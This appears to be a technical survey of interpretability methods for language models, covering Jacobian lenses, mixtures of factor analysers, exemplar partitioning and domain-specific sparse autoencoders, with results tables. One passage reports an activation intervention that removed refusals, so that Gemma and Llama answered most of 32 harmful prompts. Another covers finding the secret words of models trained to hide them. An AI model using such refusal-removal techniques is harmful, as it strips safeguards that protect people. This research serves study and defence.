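J̄ is the best single approximation to the derivatives, but the lens multiplies it by a whole activation and not by a small change. It would be more useful for this purpose if it also gave the best linear prediction of the final residual stream. Yan and colleagues prove that it does when activations follow a Gaussian distribution. If y = f(h) is the average final residual stream that follows from an activation h, then

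average of J_f(h) = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹,

and the right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares fit of y to h. The proof uses integration by parts to turn an average of slopes into a correlation between y and h.

Whether the average derivative matches the least-squares slope depends on the distribution of inputs. For example, f(h) = h³ has derivative 3h². If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 3. If h is always 1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3, but f(h) equals h at both points, so the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. The two differ because the fitted line depends only on the values of f at those points, not on how f changes near them.

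Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that activations in transformers are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues also derive the gap for other distributions. They found that in Qwen3-8B the errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian activations both shrank towards the output, which they offer as an explanation for the lens's failure in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found little readable content in the first third of the layers, but leave open whether the lens fails there or those layers hold little that the model could put into words.

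Even with Gaussian activations, the lens uses only the J̄h term of the fit and omits the constant vector added to it. This constant is the same for every activation at a given layer, so it helps predict the output but reveals nothing about a particular activation. The tuned lens includes a constant, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the constant accounted for all of the tuned lens's predictive advantage over the logit lens in early layers. Poor next-token prediction is therefore weak evidence against the Jacobian lens as a way to read an activation.

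### Which directions survive

Ostrow and colleagues ask which directions have a large effect under the mean Jacobian. They begin with a simplified model in which each Jacobian is the sum of a part shared by all contexts and a part specific to its context. The shared part is

S = sum over i of exp(Tχ_i + τγ_i) u_i v_iᵀ,

where T is the number of layers left before the output and τ is the number of tokens between source and target. Each term, called a mode, responds to a push along the input direction v_i by moving the output along u_i. Its strength grows or shrinks with depth at the rate χ_i. The number γ_i can be complex, so the effect can fade with distance along the text and also oscillate. The context-specific part has the same form, but its directions and rates change from one context to the next.

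Averaging over τ weakens the modes that fade or oscillate quickly. Averaging over contexts weakens the context-specific part to the extent that its response to the same push differs between contexts. Let η be the average overlap between two contexts' responses, from 0 for no overlap towards 1. After averaging, the context-specific part is at most √η times as strong as the strongest shared mode, so an overlap of 0.01 limits it to a tenth of that mode's strength.

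This result depends on strong assumptions. The shared input and output directions must be exactly the same in every context, the effects of depth and distance must be separable, and the context-specific part must be no larger on average than the shared part. The small overlap is also an assumption. The model therefore shows that averaging isolates shared structure where it exists, but not how much of it exists in a language model.

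A second result needs none of these assumptions. For any input direction v of length 1,

‖J̄v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v).

The magnitude a(v) is the average size of the response over all contexts and distances. The lag coherence ρ_τ(v) is the fraction of that size left after averaging over distances within each context, and the context coherence ρ_c(v) is the fraction of the remainder left after averaging over contexts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. A direction with a magnitude of 2 and coherences of 0.5 and 0.1 has a strength of 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 in the mean, while one with a magnitude of 0.5 and coherences of 0.9 has a strength of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.4. Ranking directions by their strength in the mean would therefore put the second higher, although the first has four times the effect in a typical context.

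The lens's token directions are mixtures of these strong directions. If w is the row of W_U for a token, the token's direction at layer ℓ is J̄ᵀw, which gives most weight to input directions whose average effect is strong and points along w.

Neither magnitude nor coherence depends on how much the activations vary along a direction, so the mean Jacobian can pick out directions that PCA would ignore. In the two-context example, the mean keeps only the first direction, even if 99% of the variance lies along the second. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they split each of various concept vectors into a weighted sum of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held a median of 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the intended word into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same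 size.

To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers to predict sequences generated by three hidden states that move independently round rings. They changed one property of the states at a time:

| Property varied | Quantity it should change | Order of the states under the lens |
|---|---|---|
| How long a state persists | magnitude | as predicted in every training run |
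| How fast it moves round its ring | lag coherence | as predicted in every run at the first layer tested, and all but one at the second |
| How often the display inverts it | context coherence | as predicted, but with more noise |

The third test is the most relevant to averaging over contexts. A key in the preceding token told the model whether the displayed state was inverted. For a state inverted half the time, the theory predicted that the effects would cancel, giving a context coherence of zero. The coherence in the trained transformers was much higher. The researchers suggest that transformers may favour information that doesn't depend on context. The theory predicted the order of the states better than the size of the cancellation, and the setting was far simpler than a language model.

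The theory also suggests how to recover effects that ordinary averaging discards. Weighting the Jacobian at distance τ by exp(−iωτ) before averaging favours effects that oscillate at the frequency ω. Setting ω = 0 gives an ordinary average. In the small transformers, different values of ω emphasised states that moved at different speeds. Ostrow and colleagues propose using the method in language models to separate fast-changing information, such as syntax, from slow-changing information, such as topic.

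### Individual Jacobians and their mean

Ostrow and colleagues also measured Jacobians in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They used 96 prompts from 16 datasets, including Wikipedia in six languages, code, mathematics, news, poems, contracts and recipes. At eight positions in each prompt, they computed the exact Jacobian from the middle layer to the last layer's output one token ahead. They then averaged each model's 768 matrices entry by entry.

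They took the logarithms of each Jacobian's 100 largest singular values, ran PCA on those from the individual Jacobians, and plotted the mean Jacobian's values in the same space. They then compared the subspaces spanned by the 100 strongest input directions, and did the same for the output directions. The plots illustrate their warning that a mean Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages.

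Some difference in the singular values was inevitable. The sum of the 100 largest singular values of a mean matrix can't exceed the average of that sum over the individual matrices, and it is usually smaller when the matrices differ. The plots are therefore evidence that the Jacobians vary, but not a good measure of how much. The share kept, ‖J̄‖² / (‖J̄‖² + V), would measure that. The Jacobians also cover only a distance of one token, so they give no information about cancellation between near and distant tokens.

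A mean Jacobian can differ from every Jacobian in the average, even if they all use the same directions. Ostrow and colleagues give an example in which each Jacobian assigns the same set of strengths to the same pairs of directions, but in random order. With two pairs of directions and strengths of 3 and 1, every Jacobian has one strong pair and one weak pair, but the mean approaches a strength of 2 for both. An analyst who looked only at the mean would wrongly conclude that the model is equally sensitive to both directions in a typical context.

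### Which Jacobians to include

The mean depends on which prompts and positions the analyst includes. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of source and target positions in Qwen3-8B and found that a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these were pairs of nearby positions. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones.

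They then refitted the lens on only the largest Jacobians, and counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate word was among its top 10 tokens. Averaged over six tasks, the count was:

| Position pairs included | Average count |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Largest 50% | 18.6 |
| Largest 20% | 22.1 |
| Largest 10% | 22.0 |
| Largest 1% | 16.5 |

Small Jacobians may therefore add more noise than information, though discarding nearly all the Jacobians made the lens worse. The gain did not extend to multi-step questions, where no filter based on size improved the count. Gurnee and colleagues also tried other choices, such as medians, fixed attention weights and different target positions, and found fairly similar results for all of them.

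Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, use the mean Jacobian to detect a model's uncertainty. They take words that express doubt, such as "ambiguous" and "inconclusive", convert them into directions at an intermediate layer, and subtract the directions for words that express certainty. They measure how strongly the model's activation at the end of its reasoning lies along the resulting directions. They chose the mean for the same reason as Gurnee and colleagues. They fitted the mean Jacobian themselves for one of their three models, using 100 prompts of general text.

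Among answers of similar length, the resulting score ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 66% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The entropy of the model's next-token predictions, a standard measure of uncertainty, did so 63% to 69% of the time, and combining the two worked better than either alone. Directions averaged over unrelated text were therefore useful on four question-answering benchmarks.

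The ablations in *U-Space* vary the layer and how derivatives are computed. The uncertainty score changed considerably with depth and was best in the middle to late layers. In Qwen3.5, the researchers also tried the R-Lens, which changes the backward computation to limit the build-up of errors and is meant to make early layers easier to read. It did not improve the score in those layers, which suggests that limiting these errors was not enough to fix the early layers on this task. Because the R-Lens is also an average, the comparison doesn't test the mean against prompt-specific Jacobians.

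### Choosing between the mean and one prompt's Jacobian

The mean Jacobian suits questions that require the same measurement on many prompts. An analyst who searches thousands of transcripts for signs of doubt needs one direction for "doubt" in all of them, because scores from a different map for each transcript would be hard to compare. Applying the fitted lens also takes little compute, with one matrix multiplication per layer before the unembedding.

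The Jacobian of a single prompt is better than the mean Jacobian for questions about that prompt, such as which earlier word most affected the answer or how a small intervention would change it. The mean can give the wrong direction for an effect. In an example from Ostrow and colleagues, the prompt includes the phrase "today is opposite day". An intervention that normally favours "yes" might then favour "no", and an average over ordinary text would not reveal the reversal. Unlike the detached Jacobian, neither matrix reproduces the model's output exactly.

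If an effect differs between a few recognisable kinds of prompt, the analyst can average within each kind, as Hernandez and colleagues did for single relations. In the two-context example, averaging over both contexts keeps half of the Jacobians' squared size, while averaging within each context keeps all of it. The analyst can check whether separate averages are worthwhile by computing the share kept on a sample of prompts, with enough Jacobians to make V/n small.

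## How can activation space be divided into regions with their own directions?

Averaging Jacobians within each kind of prompt requires someone to name the kinds in advance. A clustering method can instead find regions in the activations and fit a separate description to each. The mixture of factor analysers (MFA) describes each region by a centre and a few directions. Statisticians have used it since the 1990s, and Shafran and colleagues believe they are the first to apply it to language models. MFA's regions depend on where activations lie, while the polytope lens's regions depend on which units are on.

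### The model of an activation

MFA assumes that a random process in three steps produces each activation:

1. Choose one of K regions, where region k has probability π_k.
2. Draw R independent numbers, z, from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Compute x = μ_k + W_k z + ε.

The vector μ_k is the region's centre. The R columns of the matrix W_k, called loadings, are the directions in which activations in the region mainly vary. The noise ε is independent across coordinates, and all regions share its diagonal covariance matrix Ψ.

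The activations in region k then form a Gaussian cloud around μ_k with covariance

C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ.

The first term spreads the cloud along the loadings, and the second gives it some thickness in every coordinate. A full covariance matrix for Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, would take about 2.7 million numbers per region. Ten loadings take 23,040. The density of the whole mixture is

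p(x) = sum over k of π_k N(x | μ_k, C_k),

where N is the Gaussian density.

Fitting a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) gives a result similar to running PCA separately in each region, which is optimal for a general piecewise-affine autoencoder. The main differences are that MFA gives probabilities and allows more noise in some coordinates than in others. Unequal noise makes the fit depend on the choice of axes, even though the residual stream has no privileged basis.

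### Training and decomposition

Shafran and colleagues find the initial centres with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each activation to the nearest centre and then moves each centre to the average of its members. They start with random loadings, equal region probabilities and a noise variance of 1 in every coordinate. Gradient descent then adjusts the centres, loadings, probabilities and variances together to minimise the average −log p(x) over the training activations.

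The probability that region k produced a given activation is its responsibility:

R_k(x) = π_k N(x | μ_k, C_k) / p(x).

During training, each activation changes a region's parameters in proportion to that region's responsibility for it, so the regions and their directions develop together. The outcome also depends on the initial centres. When Shafran and colleagues started from random centres instead of k-means centres, training took about 39% more steps and often ended with a worse fit.

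To decompose an activation, MFA estimates its local coordinates in each region as

ẑ_k = (I + W_kᵀ Ψ⁻¹ W_k)⁻¹ W_kᵀ Ψ⁻¹ (x − μ_k),

and rebuilds it as

x̂ = sum over k of R_k(x) (μ_k + W_k ẑ_k).

A two-dimensional example shows both steps. Region A has its centre at (4, 0) and region B at (6.5, 3). Each has one loading, (0, 2), and the noise variance is 1 in both coordinates, so both regions have a variance of 1 horizontally and 5 vertically. The activation (4.5, 3) is 2 units from B's centre and 3.04 from A's. But it differs from A's centre mostly in the vertical direction, where large differences are common. If the regions are equally probable, A has 73% of the responsibility for this activation.

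In region A, the activation's local coordinate is 1.2, so the local offset is (0, 2.4) and the reconstruction from A alone is (4, 2.4). The offset is smaller than the activation's true height of 3 above the centre because a fifth of that height is treated as noise. With thousands of coordinates, small differences in fit between regions add up, so one region tends to get nearly all the responsibility. The activation is then approximately that region's centre plus its local offset.

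The centres and loadings together form a dictionary with K(1 + R) columns. With 8,000 regions (K) and 10 loadings in each (R), it has 88,000 columns. For Gemma-2-2B, this dictionary contains about 203 million numbers. The encoder and decoder of the 65,000-entry SAE that Shafran and colleagues use for comparison contain about 302 million.

### Subspaces and single loadings

Individual loadings have no fixed meaning, because different sets of loadings give the same model. For any rotation Q of the R local coordinates,

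(W_k Q)(W_k Q)ᵀ = W_k QQᵀ W_kᵀ = W_k W_kᵀ,

so the covariance and the likelihood stay the same. With two loadings w₁ and w₂, for example, one could use (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₂ − w₁)/√2 instead. If w₁ separated films by genre and w₂ separated films from television, each new loading would mix the two distinctions. The training objective gives no reason to prefer either pair, so only the subspace they span is meaningful.

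Shafran and colleagues nevertheless label single loadings, and many look meaningful. One region in Llama-3.1-8B contains activations for the word "National" in various contexts. Adding one of its loadings to an activation promoted words such as "League" and "Hockey", and adding another promoted "Commission" and "Congress". The researchers present these examples as qualitative evidence and warn that a step along one loading may not follow the region's main direction of variation. People also often disagreed about whether a loading captured meaning or grammatical form. Their average agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

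### What the regions contain

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, at layers about one third and two thirds of the way through each model. Each MFA had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with 10 loadings per region, and was trained on 100 million activations from the Pile, a large collection of text.

Narrow regions cover a single word or pattern, while broad regions cover a theme. Adding regions made more of them narrow, particularly in Gemma, but most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000 regions. Loadings more often captured differences in meaning in broad regions, and differences in form, such as capital letters or punctuation, in narrow ones.

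A broad concept can extend over several regions. For example, neighbouring regions for happiness, surprise and other feelings together covered emotions. To test how common this is, Shafran and colleagues used a language model to compare 670 regions from the 8,000-region MFAs with their three nearest neighbours. The model classified 61% of the regions as having at least one neighbour with the same theme, 36% as having at least two, and 20% as having three. On average, 39% of neighbours shared a region's theme. The paper does not report a comparison with randomly chosen regions, which would show how much of this is due to distance.

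### What the local directions add

K-means provides centres but no local directions, so comparing it with MFA shows whether the directions are useful. The table gives the mean squared reconstruction error on Wikipedia text. Activations differ in scale between layers, so errors are comparable only within a row.

| Model and layer | K-means, 32,000 regions | MFA, 1,000 regions | MFA, 8,000 regions | MFA, 32,000 regions | SAE |
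|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 6 | 1.104 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 18 | 5.966 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 4.595 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 22 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

An MFA with 1,000 regions stores 11,000 vectors and reconstructs activations at least as well as k-means with 32,000 centres. Local directions therefore improve reconstruction more per stored vector than additional centres do. This is the study's clearest evidence that activations within a region vary along a few directions.

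By Shafran and colleagues' own figures, SAEs had lower errors than MFAs at only two of the four layers, although they write that SAEs had lower errors in all settings. At layer 18 of Gemma, the largest MFA had a slightly lower error than the SAE. At layer 8 of Llama, every MFA had less than a quarter of the SAE's error, a gap so large that it may have another cause, such as a difference in scaling.

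MFA will probably do worse on unfamiliar text. When an activation is unlike any in the training data, MFA still assigns it to one of the existing regions, even if none fits.

### Comparing interpretability

Shafran and colleagues also measured how much of a decomposition people can interpret. They write an activation as a sum of vectors, label each vector as interpretable or not, and compute

IF = (total length of the interpretable vectors) / (total length of all the vectors).

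For MFA, the sum has two terms, a centre and a local offset. For an SAE, it has one term for each active entry. Over 50 activations per method, the average was 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for SAEs.

The two numbers come from different labelling procedures. An SAE entry counted as interpretable if a language model judged its published description relevant to the word and its context. For each local offset, graduate students compared the 10 activations nearest to it in the region's local coordinates with the 10 furthest away. They marked the offset as interpretable if the near ones shared a concept with it that was weak or absent among the far ones. An SAE entry with a clear meaning would therefore fail if its published description was poor, a problem that couldn't affect the offsets because they were judged without descriptions.

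Weighting by length also favours MFA. Residual stream activations typically share a large average vector, which is part of every MFA centre. If a centre of length 9 is interpretable and an offset of length 3 is not, the score is 0.75, even if most of the centre's length is common to all regions. An SAE can put the shared average in its decoder's constant term, which the score leaves out. The result shows that MFA gives short decompositions whose parts people can often recognise, but the gap of 0.67 is not a reliable measure of its advantage.

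### Finding the variable that controls an answer

A stronger test is whether changing part of an activation changes the model's answer as intended. Shafran and colleagues used two sets of tasks from MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods. A method must isolate the model's representation of an entity's continent, country or language in the RAVEL tasks, and of the correct option's position in the multiple-choice task, MCQA.

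The MFA and SAE scores both use labelled examples to select which of the method's vectors to intervene on. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) applies the same kind of selection as a supervised baseline. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the labels to learn the directions themselves. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Task | MFA | SAE | PCA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 85.7 | 71.7 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
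| | Language | 64.0 | 58.9 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 60.0 | 56.1 | 53.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | MCQA | 80.2 | 64.9 | 77.9 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 81.6 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 67.3 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 62.8 | 57.6 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| | MCQA | 70.5 | 65.6 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs on every task and came close to DAS on several RAVEL tasks. On MCQA, MFA scored 12 points below DAS in Gemma and 21 points below it in Llama, where MFA also scored below PCA.

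For this comparison, Shafran and colleagues trained new MFAs on the benchmark's own training split instead of using the ones trained on the Pile. They tried 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and reported the best settings. The SAEs were large, publicly available, general-purpose ones. MFA's lead could therefore come from its training data as well as its regions.

### How much of the gain is due to locality?

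To test whether the regions matter, Shafran and colleagues fitted a single factor analyser, which uses one centre and one set of loadings for all inputs. It had as many loadings as one MFA region and matched the full MFA's score on RAVEL. The MFA's advantage over SAEs on these tasks therefore doesn't require dividing activation space. It may come from the training data, the noise model or the small number of directions to choose from.

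On MCQA, the single factor analyser scored only 35.0% in Gemma and 34.8% in Llama, far below MFA. Shafran and colleagues take this as evidence that harder tasks need locality, but PCA, which is also global, did about as well as MFA, with 77.9% in Gemma and 74.3% in Llama. The single analyser had 25 or 50 directions in total, while an MFA with 250 regions has that many in each region, so its low scores show only that a few dozen directions from one factor analyser were not enough.

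Another ablation, on Gemma, used only the MFA's centres. The RAVEL scores barely changed (86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country), but the MCQA score fell from 80% to 39%. In the MFA, then, the region an activation is in shows the entity's continent, while the position of the correct option depends on where the activation lies inside the region.

### Steering towards a centre

An MFA centre is a location in activation space, so Shafran and colleagues steer by moving the activation part of the way towards it:

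x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ_k = x + α(μ_k − x).

The direction of the push, μ_k − x, depends on the activation x, as in other input-dependent steering methods. The push also shrinks the original activation, leaving only 60% of it when α = 0.4. This may explain why the text was usually less fluent than with SAE steering.

They steered continuations of "I think that" towards 250 randomly chosen centres or SAE entries in each layer. A language model scored each continuation from 0 to 2 on fluency and on how well it expressed the concept. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two at the best steering strength. MFA's median score was roughly double the SAE's in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, although MFA did worse than the SAE at Llama's layer 8. Asking for the concept in the prompt and ReFT-r1, which learns an intervention from labelled examples, both worked better than any unsupervised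 method. MFAs with more regions did not consistently steer better.

Part of the advantage comes from the type of intervention. In a separate test on 100 centres or SAE entries at layer 18 of Gemma, the average scores were:

| Vector | Add it to the activation | Move the activation towards it |
|---|---|---|
| MFA centre | 0.124 | 0.240 |
| SAE direction | 0.195 | 0.177 |

Each method did better with the intervention suited to it, and the main experiment used that one. The two resulting scores differ by 0.045, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.2 among the vectors. With about 100 vectors in each group, the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors.

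The steering experiment also doesn't test the local directions, because it uses only the centres. Steering with K-means centres for comparison would show whether MFA's local directions help it place its centres better.

### Regions shared by images and text

*Through the LENS* (Kachko, Lapid and colleagues, 2026) applies MFA to vision-language models, which process image patches and text tokens in the same residual stream. Studies of such models often find that images and text occupy separate parts of activation space, but LENS looks for regions that contain both.

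Images produce far more tokens than captions, so the researchers sampled equal numbers of image and text positions from each image-caption pair, up to 10 of each. They trained MFAs with 8,192 regions and 10 loadings at three layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They counted a region as mixed if neither kind of token made up 80% of its members.

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
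|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 mixed regions | 55 | 472 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 464 | 61 | 128 |

Kachko and colleagues relate the difference to how the models take in images. LLaVA receives image features only at its input, while Qwen3-VL also receives them at several early layers. This explanation is tentative because the two models differ in many ways besides their architecture. The pattern was the same across thresholds in both models, and across numbers of regions and loadings in LLaVA. Even in the most mixed layer, about 94% of regions contained mostly one kind of token.

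A mixed region doesn't always represent one shared concept. One in Qwen3-VL grouped pictures of polar bears with text about them, but one in LLaVA, labeled "space exploration and launch activities", included text about a tennis player and a pop artist who each "launches" something. The LLaVA region seems to combine pictures related to space with text that uses "launch" in different senses.

Kachko and colleagues then steered the models by moving image tokens, text tokens or both towards the centre of a region. At LLaVA's layer 8, moving image tokens towards centres of image regions gave a median score of 1.31 out of 2, compared with 0.23 for an SAE designed for vision-language models and 0.09 for a difference of means. Moving them towards centres of text regions worked nearly as well (1.24).

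The baselines were at some disadvantage, since the difference of means came from text sentences only and was unlikely to suit image tokens. The results also describe favourable cases, because a language model chose 100 regions with concrete, easily tested labels. The SAE concepts went through the same kind of filter. In late layers, MFA steering was much less reliable, and the difference of means often did better on concepts from text regions.

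Forty people rated 80 of the outputs. The median score was 1.64 for MFA, 1.43 for prompting, 0.31 for the SAE and 0.30 for the difference of means. Prompting was slightly better than MFA in LLaVA, and MFA was clearly better in Qwen3-VL.

LENS can also compare images with text. It represents each input as a list of its responsibilities and its local coordinates weighted by those responsibilities. Two inputs can have similar lists only if they share regions. Kachko and colleagues used these lists to match photographs of 1,000 kinds of object to images of their written names. In Qwen3-VL's late layer, the correct match ranked first 48.6% of the time, compared with 14.9% for raw activations.

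However, this gain may come from centring the activations rather than from locality. When raw activations share a large average vector, the angles between them are all small and reflect little of their content. MFA removes much of that shared part by measuring offsets from each centre. Subtracting a single global mean would also remove it, so the comparison needs a baseline that does this.

### Regions around observed activations

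Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divides activation space with a simpler algorithm that has no training by gradient descent. It first subtracts an average vector from each activation and scales the result to length 1. It then processes activations as they arrive:

1. Find the closest stored activation, called an exemplar.
2. If it is within a threshold distance, add the new activation to that exemplar's region.
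3. Otherwise, store the new activation as the exemplar of a new region.

The process stops when a full batch (16,384 activations in the main experiments) creates no new region. The analyst sets the resolution by choosing the threshold as a percentile of the distances between activations, and the number of regions then depends on the data. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the 10th percentile gave 203 regions and the 1st percentile gave 20,295.

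Each region's only direction is the average of its members, so it lacks the local directions that MFA provides, but it comes with a real example that the analyst can inspect. The method also needs relatively few activations. One dictionary used 3.6 million, about a thousandth of the number used to train a comparable SAE, although the two methods do different amounts of computation per activation.

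The order of the data affects which regions form. Suppose activations lie at angles of 0°, 15° and 30° and the threshold is 20°. In that order, 0° becomes an exemplar, 15° joins it and 30° starts a second region. If 15° arrives first, the other two join it and there is only one region. Rumbelow found that large, tight regions changed least between runs. The fifth of regions predicted to be most stable, based on size and tightness, had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 with their counterparts in other runs, compared with about 0.6 for the fifth predicted to be least stable.

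### What exemplar partitioning detects

One test used AxBench, which measures how well a method can tell texts that contain a concept from texts that do not. For each of 500 concepts, Rumbelow used labelled examples to choose the best region, then tested it on new texts. The score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 (supervised) | 0.965 |
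| Difference of means (supervised) | 0.946 |
| Exemplar partitioning, region averages | 0.937 |
| Bag of words (supervised) | 0.931 |
| SAE, with entries chosen in the same way | 0.911 |
| Exemplar partitioning, exemplars | 0.832 |

The bag-of-words classifier nearly matched exemplar partitioning using only the words in a text, not activations, so the benchmark doesn't require much beyond recognising vocabulary. The test also scores each text by its highest cosine similarity to the chosen region's average, whether or not any of the text's tokens belong to that region. Clustering is therefore used to find good directions, which the test applies globally.

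To study refusal, Rumbelow also partitioned the final-token activations of 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts. At the best layer of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, at least 99% of the harmful prompts were in regions with no harmless ones. Grouping the prompts by their words placed only 27% in such regions, so vocabulary explains little of the separation.

To test whether these regions affect behaviour, Rumbelow took the subspace spanned by the averages of the harmful regions and replaced each activation's component in it with the average for harmless regions. At layer 14, Gemma then answered 28 of 32 harmful prompts and Llama 29, compared with none before. At the other layers tested, the change produced far fewer answers, even where harmful and harmless prompts were most clearly separated. Because the intervention uses one subspace for all prompts, it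 shows that local regions can help find a global subspace that affects behaviour, but not that different regions need different treatment.

Exemplar partitioning can also find regions that appear only after fine-tuning. Rumbelow tested 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. In 17 of them, the secret word was among the four tokens closest to the average of at least one new region. Two more had regions with related words. But Rumbelow already knew the secret words when picking the best region. A rule that used only the two regions that gained the most members succeeded in 13 of the 21.

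### The cost of sorting instead of adding

A region number keeps only part of the information in an activation. Rumbelow trained classifiers to predict properties of texts, such as their topic or sentiment, from the share of tokens in each region. They were 78.6% accurate with 203 regions and about 87% accurate with 20,295, compared with 95.9% for raw activations.

The missing information is often about less prominent features. In a small experiment, Rumbelow used prompts that contained a colour in brackets followed by another colour, such as "40 (blue) red". A coarse partition gave three regions, one for each final colour, and a finer one gave six, one for each ordered pair. No setting gave a region for "blue in brackets" whatever the final colour was.

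The number of regions can grow quickly when features combine. Suppose a word's activation is the sum of three effects, one each for its colour, language and grammatical role, and there are 10 colours, 4 languages and 5 roles. Giving each combination its own region takes 200 regions. A dictionary whose directions can be added together needs only 19 directions, one for each colour, language and role.

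MFA falls between the two. It can use one region per colour and local directions for language and role. Four languages vary along three directions and five roles along four, so each of the ten regions needs a centre and seven loadings, which makes 80 vectors in total. But each region has its own copy of the language directions, so an analyst who found the direction from French to English in the region for "red" would have to find it again in the region for "blue", even if it were the same in both.

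## Does a feature dictionary improve when trained on a narrow set of inputs?

Clustering finds regions in the activations. A simpler local method is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) only on text about one subject, such as medicine. This method is local only in a loose sense, because a person defines the region by choosing the texts.

Narrow training could help because an SAE has a fixed number of dictionary entries, and each entry reduces the average error in proportion to how often it is useful. Suppose medical text makes up 0.1% of a broad collection, and a clinical concept occurs at one in 10,000 medical tokens and nowhere else. It then occurs at one in 10 million tokens of the whole collection. A general concept that occurs at one in a million tokens of every kind of text is ten times as common as the clinical concept in the whole collection, but only a hundredth as common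 in the medical text. If an entry for either concept removes the same amount of error when active, broad training favours the general concept and medical training favours the clinical one.

Even very large dictionaries have gaps. O'Neill and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million entries covered only about 60% of them. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) repeat an estimate that capturing a concept found once in a billion tokens might require a dictionary of a billion entries.

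### Dark matter

Researchers call the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct its "dark matter". Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split this error into two parts. For an activation h with reconstruction ĥ, they fit the matrix B that best predicts the error from h:

h − ĥ = Bh + n.

Bh is the linear error, and the remainder n is the nonlinear error.

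A missing dictionary entry produces linear error. If all the directions are at right angles to each other and the SAE lacks only the unit direction d, the error is (d·h)d, which equals Bh when B = ddᵀ. A threshold can produce nonlinear error. If an entry outputs its coefficient c when c is above 1 and zero otherwise, the error is c below the threshold and zero above it, which no linear function can match.

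Linear error can have other causes, however. An SAE that made every reconstruction 10% too short would have an error of 0.1h, which is linear in the activation h even if no dictionary entry is missing. Engels and colleagues found shrinkage of about this size in GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. But the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, whereas pure shrinkage would give 1.

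They fitted B on 150,000 activations from general text and tested it on another 97,000. B predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, and less for wider SAEs. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active entries stayed the same. Adding entries therefore reduced only the linear part of the error.

The researchers compared the two parts by training a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the SAE trained on the linear error, and its entries were slightly harder to interpret. The gap is small, so the nonlinear error may also contain some features that an SAE could learn. If the capacity argument is right, training on a narrow domain should mainly reduce the linear error.

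### A dictionary for medicine

O'Neill and colleagues, from the company Parsed, tested this at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They compared their medical SAEs with GemmaScope SAEs on medical text. The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity. They also did better on a measure called loss recovered:

1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model).

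L_model is the language model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is its loss when a vector of zeros replaces the activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%.

To score interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each entry and then used it to predict which texts would activate the entry. The medical SAE scored higher, but it also had about twice as many entries as the GemmaScope SAE (about 65,000 versus 32,000). The scores also don't measure clinical relevance. In the paper's examples, a GemmaScope entry for the word "often" scored 0.98 out of 1, higher than the 0.94 for a medical SAE entry for taste sensations.

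As the capacity argument predicts, less of the error was linear for the medical SAEs than for GemmaScope. But after the linear correction was added to the SAE's output, the unexplained share of the activations' variance was higher for the medical SAEs. This casts doubt on O'Neill and colleagues' conclusion that a domain SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires.

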